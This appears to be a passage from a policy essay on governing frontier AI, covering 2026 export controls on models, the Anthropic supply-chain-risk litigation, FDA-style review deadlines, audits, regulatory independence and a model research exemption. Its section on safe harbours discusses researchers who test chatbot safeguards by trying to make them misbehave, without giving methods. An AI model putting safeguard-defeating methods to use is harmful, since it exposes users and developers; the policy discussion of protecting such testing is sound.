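In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the export controls, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together amount to licensing. Because no rules are public, he writes, the president could hypothetically give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other. He has found no case of this, and his organisation is a regular critic of the administration. Still, he concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration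 might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

Sceptics of regulation can't take much comfort from the episode. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* opposed a central AI regulator in 2025, and the US still had none in June 2026. Officials imposed something close to licensing anyway, without an AI licensing law, by using a power they already had. That power came with fewer procedural checks than a new agency would probably have faced.

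The Brennan Center also doubts that the government has the staff to run the tests well. One of the agencies responsible, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, reportedly helped delay the executive order and dropped his opposition only after the review period shrank to 30 days.

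### The Pentagon dispute

Critics also suspect that the government was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that can keep a company's products out of military work.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully in designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge had found against the government by June, according to the Brennan Center. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk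 Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The rulings concern different legal powers, so both could survive. The California decision is the best evidence that officials used a security power to punish a company for what it said. The appeals decision shows that judges may accept a security reason for treating the same company similarly. Neither court ruled on the export controls.

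The evidence that the June directive was retaliation is weaker. The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, and it gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI only a request. But according to the official, Anthropic had also received a request and turned it down, which would explain the difference without retaliation. The administration restricted OpenAI's model within two weeks, lifted the controls on Anthropic's after 18 days and later signed an accord with both companies. The administration's allies have denied that the directive had any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

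If the government had published its criteria, outsiders could have tested the suspicion more easily by comparing Fable with those criteria and with its competitors. Publication would also have helped the government if it was acting in good faith. This matters especially to universities, which rely on the same government for research grants and student visas. Anthropic could afford to fight two designations in court, but a laboratory that failed to become a trusted partner might never learn that it had been considered.

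## Designing an oversight body that resists capture and overreach

A laboratory that wanted early access to a restricted model in 2026 had no published test to meet, no deadline for an answer and nobody to appeal to. Lawmakers can provide all of these, and other fields of regulation have tried most of them. But anything that makes it easier to exempt harmless work can also make it easier for a company to pass off dangerous work as harmless. Protections against overreach therefore need to be combined with protections against capture, and the two sometimes conflict.

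### Exemptions that officials can't narrow

The strongest protection for harmless research is an exemption written into the statute, like the compute thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. Officials can't narrow it on their own after a scare, but this also means that closing a dangerous loophole takes another vote by the legislature.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper on a planned British AI bill, recommended initially exempting developers with few resources, but leaving thresholds and other technical details to expert bodies because AI changes quickly. A law can combine the two approaches by guaranteeing an exemption below a certain amount of compute and letting the agency exempt more projects by ordinary rulemaking. Officials could then widen an exemption that was too narrow, but they would need the legislature,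 or a temporary emergency power, to tighten one that was too loose.

### Notification in place of permission

An agency can also let researchers notify it of their work instead of asking permission. Australia does this for early drug trials, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026). A company notifies the regulator, which doesn't assess data at that point, and an ethics committee reviews the science and the ethics. Companies started 75 early-stage cancer trials in Australia in 2022, up from 18 in 2012, and most of the sponsors were young North American firms.

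These figures show that companies like the Australian system, but they don't show that its trials are as safe as American ones. The foundation's report came out of a meeting that a biotechnology trade association paid for and whose participants had an interest in faster trials. Australia also kept the review but moved it to committees, and the participants thought this worked because the committees were well staffed. Most universities have no equivalent committee to review AI experiments. If an AI agency accepted notices without checking any of them, it would have a list of exempt projects but little idea how many of them qualified.

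### The 30-day rule for drug trials

A deadline gives officials a chance to object but prevents them from blocking research by failing to act. In the United States, a trial's sponsor must send the FDA an application before first testing a new drug on people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees, unless the FDA orders a clinical hold.

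The FDA's drug centre lets most applications through. In the 2013 fiscal year it received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold. More than half of those 125 became active within a year. Research applicants fared about as well as commercial ones.

The hold rate can change a great deal, however. At the FDA's centre for biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies, it fell from 26% in the 2021 fiscal year to 8.4% by the third quarter of 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). An FDA official credited earlier meetings with applicants, new procedures for ordering holds and better staff training. The products probably didn't become three times safer in three years, so an applicant's chances of avoiding a hold depended partly on how the agency worked.

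The 30-day rule reduces false positives caused by slow officials, but it has moved some of the delay to before companies apply. Preparatory safety studies typically take 12 to 18 months. Some of that work is necessary, but a senior official writes in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that companies routinely submit too much data because they fear a hold and aren't sure what the agency needs. In September the FDA (2026) launched a pilot programme to review parts of an application before the 30 days begin, so that companies can fix problems earlier. The pilot stopped taking applicants at the end of October, so it is too early to know whether it helps.

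Silence also works poorly as permission. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that investors distrust it and that some trial sites refuse to start without a letter from the FDA. A cautious university would probably treat silence from an AI agency the same way. The agency could avoid this cheaply by sending every applicant an automatic letter on day 30.

A deadline can cause false negatives if the agency has too few reviewers. The FDA's drug centre received 1,960 new applications in 2025, 750 of them for research, according to its *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. If an AI agency received as many and spent 40 hours on each, it would need about 45 full-time reviewers. With ten, it would have to let most projects through unread or order holds just to gain time. Legislators could allow one 30-day extension if the reviewer explains in writing what she still needs to find out.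 That would help with a few difficult projects, but not with a permanent staff shortage.

### Reasons, appeals and courts

If officials must explain in writing why they stopped a project, they at least need a reason, and the researcher learns what to change. Participants at the foundation's meeting wanted every hold letter to state the problem, the legal basis for the hold and a way to resolve it. Commerce gave Anthropic much less in June 2026. Written reasons take staff time, and lawyers may turn them into boilerplate, but an appeal is hard to run without them.

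Some companies once asked the FDA to let them exhaust their appeals before a hold on a trial took effect, except where people's safety or rights were at stake. The agency pointed out that its reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should begin. Letting every disputed trial go ahead during an appeal would have defeated the purpose of a hold. Instead, once a company has answered all the objections, the FDA must send a letter within 30 days keeping or lifting the hold.

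Courts are more independent than any internal appeals body, but a two-year lawsuit is no use to a doctoral student. A small panel of people who didn't make the original decision could hear appeals within a month, with the courts as a last resort.

The panel should also hear challenges from members of the public who think the agency has exempted something dangerous, since the researcher who benefits won't complain. Opponents of a field could abuse this right, just as some opponents of recombinant DNA research used environmental lawsuits to try to stop it. To limit the damage, the law could let an exempt project continue during a challenge unless the panel finds a serious and immediate danger.

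### Safe harbours for people who test AI models

Company rules, like government rules, can obstruct harmless research. A researcher who tests a commercial chatbot's safeguards by trying to make it misbehave may be breaking the company's terms of service. The company can close her account or sue her. A legal safe harbour would protect her if she followed certain rules, such as leaving other people's data alone and reporting flaws to the company before publishing them.

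Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, urged Congress to create a safe harbor for researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for such protection. Klyman and colleagues explained that much of the existing research comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they study, and that less well-connected researchers may not dare to take the risk. They also supported an exemption from copyright law but thought it wouldn't be enough, because researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Several companies had told Klyman and colleagues that they wouldn't change their policies unless the government made them.

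A safe harbour reduces both kinds of error because it protects harmless research and helps outsiders find dangerous models that a regulator has missed. But Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that safety testing adds no risk. A company often can't tell a researcher's attack from a criminal's at the time, and a method for defeating safeguards is dangerous until the company fixes them. Reporting a flaw privately first reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

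The proposed safe harbour wouldn't have helped the researchers who lost access to Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers reported a flaw in it, because the government, not Anthropic, ordered the restriction. To cover such cases, a law would have to require officials to consider research access before they restrict a model.

### Sandboxes and expiry dates

Under the EU's AI Act, developers who test a system in a regulatory sandbox don't face administrative fines for breaking the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the supervising authority's guidance in good faith. They remain liable for harm to others. This suits the hospital that wants to try its stroke tool on patients, because the project is risky enough to need supervision and its risks are hard to judge from documents alone. But each project takes up a lot of official time, so a sandbox would be a wasteful way to deal with hundreds of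 harmless student projects. Regulators who work closely with a company for months may also come to see things its way.

Expiry dates are an easy remedy for temporary restrictions that nobody gets around to lifting. If NIH's 2025 suspensions had expired after four months unless officials renewed them project by project, the delay in writing the new policy would not have kept every flagged laboratory waiting. But a justified restriction may also lapse because officials are busy or legislators are deadlocked.

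If the exemption itself had an expiry date, researchers would lose their protection if the legislature failed to renew it, and large companies would have a regular opportunity to lobby for changes. A compulsory review every few years, with the exemption continuing in the meantime, avoids both problems, although it gives legislators less reason to act on the findings.

### Giving outsiders real power

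The usual remedies for capture keep officials at a distance from companies. An agency can give its staff less discretion, oversee several industries at once or rotate its inspectors. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, objected that these remedies also prevent useful cooperation, because the conditions that let a regulator and a company learn to trust each other also allow capture. They proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party, which would see the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and have the same right to sue or prosecute. A company would then gain less from winning over an official, because the group could still enforce the law.

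*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* replies that this proposal gives too little weight to the influence of interest groups. A public-interest group has its own donors and staff to please. In AI policy, a group that wants to stop frontier development might oppose every exemption, while one that depends on technology companies for money might support them all. Choosing a single group to represent the public would therefore be risky. Several groups with different views would be harder to capture. At least one seat should go to researchers from small laboratories, who have the most to lose from a narrow exemption and the least money for lobbying.

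After outsiders joined NIH's recombinant DNA committee, it relaxed its rules without abandoning them, which is an encouraging precedent for mixed membership. But the committee only advised NIH's director, so the case is weaker evidence for giving outsiders the power to enforce a law.

Limits on moving between agencies and companies are more familiar. A law might bar officials, for two years after they leave, from working for any company they regulated. This reduces their temptation to please a future employer, a temptation that mainly causes false negatives. But it also makes government jobs less attractive to AI specialists, whom agencies already struggle to hire. An agency with fewer specialists will make more mistakes of both kinds.

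Reiss (2012) argues that closeness between regulators and industry can serve the public, partly because companies can warn officials about a rule's unintended consequences. Reiss also argues that when it does so is an empirical question. A narrower limit would keep more of that benefit by letting officials come from industry and return to it, while barring them from deciding cases that involve a recent employer or a company with which they are discussing a job.

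### Who pays for oversight

An agency that depends on yearly appropriations has to worry about what legislators think, and companies can lobby them to cut its budget. An agency that charges a fee for each approval has a reason to please the companies that pay it. A levy on all frontier developers, set by a formula in the law, avoids both problems because the amount doesn't depend on what the agency decides. The Tony Blair Institute sees a strong case for exploring industry contributions to safety testing, which it describes as standard practice in many other regulated sectors. Universities could be exempt from the levy.

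Secure funding protects an agency only if its head wants to spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of from yearly appropriations, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 a new acting head, who wanted a much smaller bureau, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau didn't need its next instalment. Independent funding also removes one of the main ways elected representatives can restrain an agency that oversteps its powers.

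### Separate testers and private auditors

The Tony Blair Institute wanted Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to become an independent body by law but not a regulator. It argued that companies cooperate with the institute because they trust its technical work, and that regulatory powers would threaten this trust. Separating testing from regulation also makes capture and overreach harder to hide. If a tester reports that a model is dangerous and the regulator exempts it anyway, the regulator has to explain why. A regulator that holds up a project the testers consider harmless will look unreasonable.

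But the regulator may ignore the testers, and if the testers lack legal powers, they may depend on companies for access to models. The testers also need to be independent. The Tony Blair Institute cites Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become independent but never did, and was less effective as a result.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, goes further and proposes that governments set the safety results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that performed badly. This could bring in experts whom the government can't afford to hire. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

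A developer may choose whichever private regulator is easiest to satisfy. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be and suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

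The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Rechecking an AI auditor's work is also harder, because judging whether an AI model is dangerous is much harder than measuring smoke. Still, the experiment is good evidence against letting developers choose their own auditors, as Illinois's law does. A September 2026 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits.

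### What a random audit can find

Random audits let an agency trust most researchers to classify their own work without trusting all of them. Suppose 400 projects declare themselves low-risk and eight of them are wrong. If the agency reviews a random 25%, it does 100 reviews instead of 400 and finds two of the eight on average. Each wrong project has a 75% chance of escaping, so the chance that all eight escape is about

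0.75^8 ≈ 0.10

The agency therefore has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. Smaller audits are much less reliable.

| Share audited | Reviews | Wrong projects found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 10% | 40 | 0.8 | 57% |
| 25% | 100 | 2 | 90% |
| 50% | 200 | 4 | 99.6% |

The 2026 gain-of-function policy sets no minimum for its audits, so a review body that audited 5% would comply but, in this example, would probably find nothing.

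If the agency finds at least one wrong project, it learns that it has a problem, but a 25% audit still misses six of the eight on average. The most dangerous kinds of work, where one undetected project could cause a catastrophe, therefore need review in advance. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 70% of the wrong projects they examine, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 79%.

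An audit also gives a rough estimate of the error rate. Finding two wrong declarations in a sample of 100 suggests that about 2% of all the declarations are wrong, but the true figure could plausibly be from well under 1% to about 7%. An audit can also find no errors when some exist. If ten of the 400 projects had wrong declarations, a 25% audit would miss all ten about 6% of the time.

The agency can find more of the wrong projects by using what it already knows. Suppose 40 of the 400 projects are close to the boundary, and six of the eight wrong ones are among them. If the agency reviews all 40 and a random 60 of the rest, it still does 100 reviews but finds more than six wrong projects on average instead of two. The random reviews still matter because officials may be mistaken about which projects are dangerous, and because random selection gives every researcher some chance of a review.

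Audits deter deliberate cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If a company saves $200,000 by misclassifying a project and has a 25% chance of being audited, the penalty has to exceed $800,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Large penalties for honest mistakes, however, would push universities to classify harmless work as risky. It would be better to let researchers correct honest mistakes without punishment and reserve fines for people who hide or falsify information.

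### Publishing both error rates

The same method can measure false positives. If the agency holds 60 projects in a year, a second panel could re-review 15 of them without knowing the original verdict. If the panel considers five harmless, the agency has probably held about 20 projects needlessly. No sample can include experiments that researchers never proposed, but an anonymous yearly survey could record what they gave up and why.

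Publishing both rates would give officials a reason to care about needless delay, which otherwise has few consequences for them. The FDA's experience suggests that such numbers can get attention. The Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports that in March 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of a congressional health subcommittee wrote to the head of the FDA's biologics centre about a reported increase in clinical holds. The centre's hold rate had already begun to fall and then dropped much further, although a centre official gave other reasons for the decline.

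An agency that wants to look accurate could manipulate its published error rates by defining errors narrowly or giving the second reviews to loyal staff. A separate testing body should therefore choose the samples and do the reviews.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

American lawmakers used to protect regulators from political pressure by creating commissions whose members the president could fire only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6 to 3 on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission. President Trump had fired the commission's two Democratic members in 2025 because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. The court held that people who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will, and it counted making binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and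 suing companies as executive power. A federal AI regulator would do at least one of these things, so the president could almost certainly fire its head at will.

The majority argued that independence weakens democracy because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and when a president's subordinates use power badly, the people "know whom to blame". The argument has some force for AI, since voters would find it hard to correct an independent agency that blocked useful research for years. But a research exemption would be a small issue in a presidential election, and a university that lost its exemption couldn't expect voters to notice. The ruling also makes it easier for a company to get its way by persuading one person in the White House.

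The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that Congress can still write procedures that agencies must follow, require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or require more than a simple majority for a decision. If a commission had three members from one party and two from the other, requiring four votes to narrow the research exemption would mean that at least one member of each party had to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act. A president could also fire the two minority members and leave their seats empty. The remaining three could then not narrow the exemption, even to close a dangerous loophole.

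Under the ruling, an independent body that only tested models, audited declarations and reported the results to Congress may have a better claim to protection than a regulator. The court declined to define the limits of executive power, and it cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers of "an investigative and informative nature". The testing body's claim is an inference from a question the court left open, and the three dissenting justices predicted that such questions would cause chaos in the lower courts. The ruling doesn't cover state agencies, which depend on state constitutions.

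### Openness against security

Publishing reasons and error rates and including outside members all require openness, but some facts about dangerous AI should stay secret. This conflict is limited because most of the information researchers need isn't dangerous. An agency can publish its criteria, deadlines and error rates while keeping its test questions and the details of unfixed flaws secret. A few outside members with security clearances could examine the secret material and say publicly whether the agency had followed its own rules. But clearance takes time, and the government can use it to keep out its critics.

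American law also limits the government's power to keep academic research secret. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that courts would probably accept a licensing system for releasing AI models. They think a system for classifying AI research would be much harder to defend, because it would ban publication in advance. Courts presume that such a ban is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. This presumption protects a researcher's paper better than her model, since Mark and Scher think free speech law probably doesn't cover model weights.

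### A model exemption, clause by clause

Suppose Congress decided to require a licence for training or modifying general-purpose AI models. An exemption for low-risk research might have the following clauses.

*Clause 1. Research that uses less than 10^24 operations is exempt without notice. Research that uses between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, or modifies a frontier model, is exempt after notice. Neither exemption covers a short list of dangerous activities.* At the chip rental prices used earlier, 10^24 operations would cost about $1.4 million, so nearly all academics could ignore the agency. The list would cover small but dangerous projects, such as training a model to design pathogens. The clause applies equally to universities, companies and independent researchers. They keep the exemption if they post a model with a paper, but lose it if they sell the model or use it to treat patients.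 The main drawback is that the agency would have no record of the smallest projects, so it would have to look for mistakes in published papers and would miss unpublished work.

*Clause 2. A notice is one page long and states the compute, the starting model, the purpose, the funder and who will have access.* An auditor can check most of these facts. A company can still describe product development as research, so the agency would treat commercial projects as close to the boundary and audit all of them.

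*Clause 3. Work may begin 30 days after notice unless the agency objects in writing. The agency may extend this period once, by 30 days, with reasons. It sends a dated letter when the period ends.* The letter gives the university's lawyers a presumption that the project is exempt, as the abandoned online tool for human subjects research would have done. The university then has less reason to add its own review.

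*Clause 4. Nobody faces a penalty for an honest mistake that they correct promptly. Companies may not ban or sue researchers who test their models in good faith. An order that restricts a model must say whether exempt researchers keep access, and why.* The last requirement would have forced Commerce to consider foreign graduate students in June 2026, but it wouldn't have guaranteed them access. Some careless people would escape punishment by claiming their mistakes were honest, and companies would have to tolerate some tests that look like attacks.

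*Clause 5. A separate testing body audits all notified projects near the boundary and at least 25% of the others, chosen at random. It assigns the auditors and pays them from a levy on frontier developers.* Exempt researchers must also report serious accidents within 72 hours. If the body received 400 notices a year, 40 of them for projects near the boundary, it would do 130 audits a year.

*Clause 6. The agency may stop an exempt project immediately if it finds a serious danger. The order expires after 30 days unless an appeals panel confirms it. Anyone may ask the panel to review an exemption, and either side may go to court.* The panel would include security specialists, researchers from small laboratories and members of public-interest groups with different views. Members could not hear cases about a recent employer. Thirty days may be too short for a difficult case, so the panel would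 sometimes have to confirm an order before it was sure.

*Clause 7. The agency may widen the exemption by an ordinary public rule. It may narrow the exemption for at most 180 days unless Congress agrees to longer. The testing body publishes both error rates every year and recommends changes.* This clause favours researchers. If a new technique made small models much more dangerous and Congress did nothing for 180 days, the agency would have to restore the old exemption, though it could still stop individual projects under clause 6.

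After *Trump v. Slaughter*, some of the clauses would be more secure than others. The first three would mostly protect researchers even from a hostile agency head, because a small project needs no decision from the agency and a larger one can start if the agency doesn't object. A hostile head could still object to every notice, and researchers would then depend on the appeals panel and the courts. A head who wanted to please companies could ignore what the auditors found, but Congress and the public could at least learn from the audit reports which projects to ask about.
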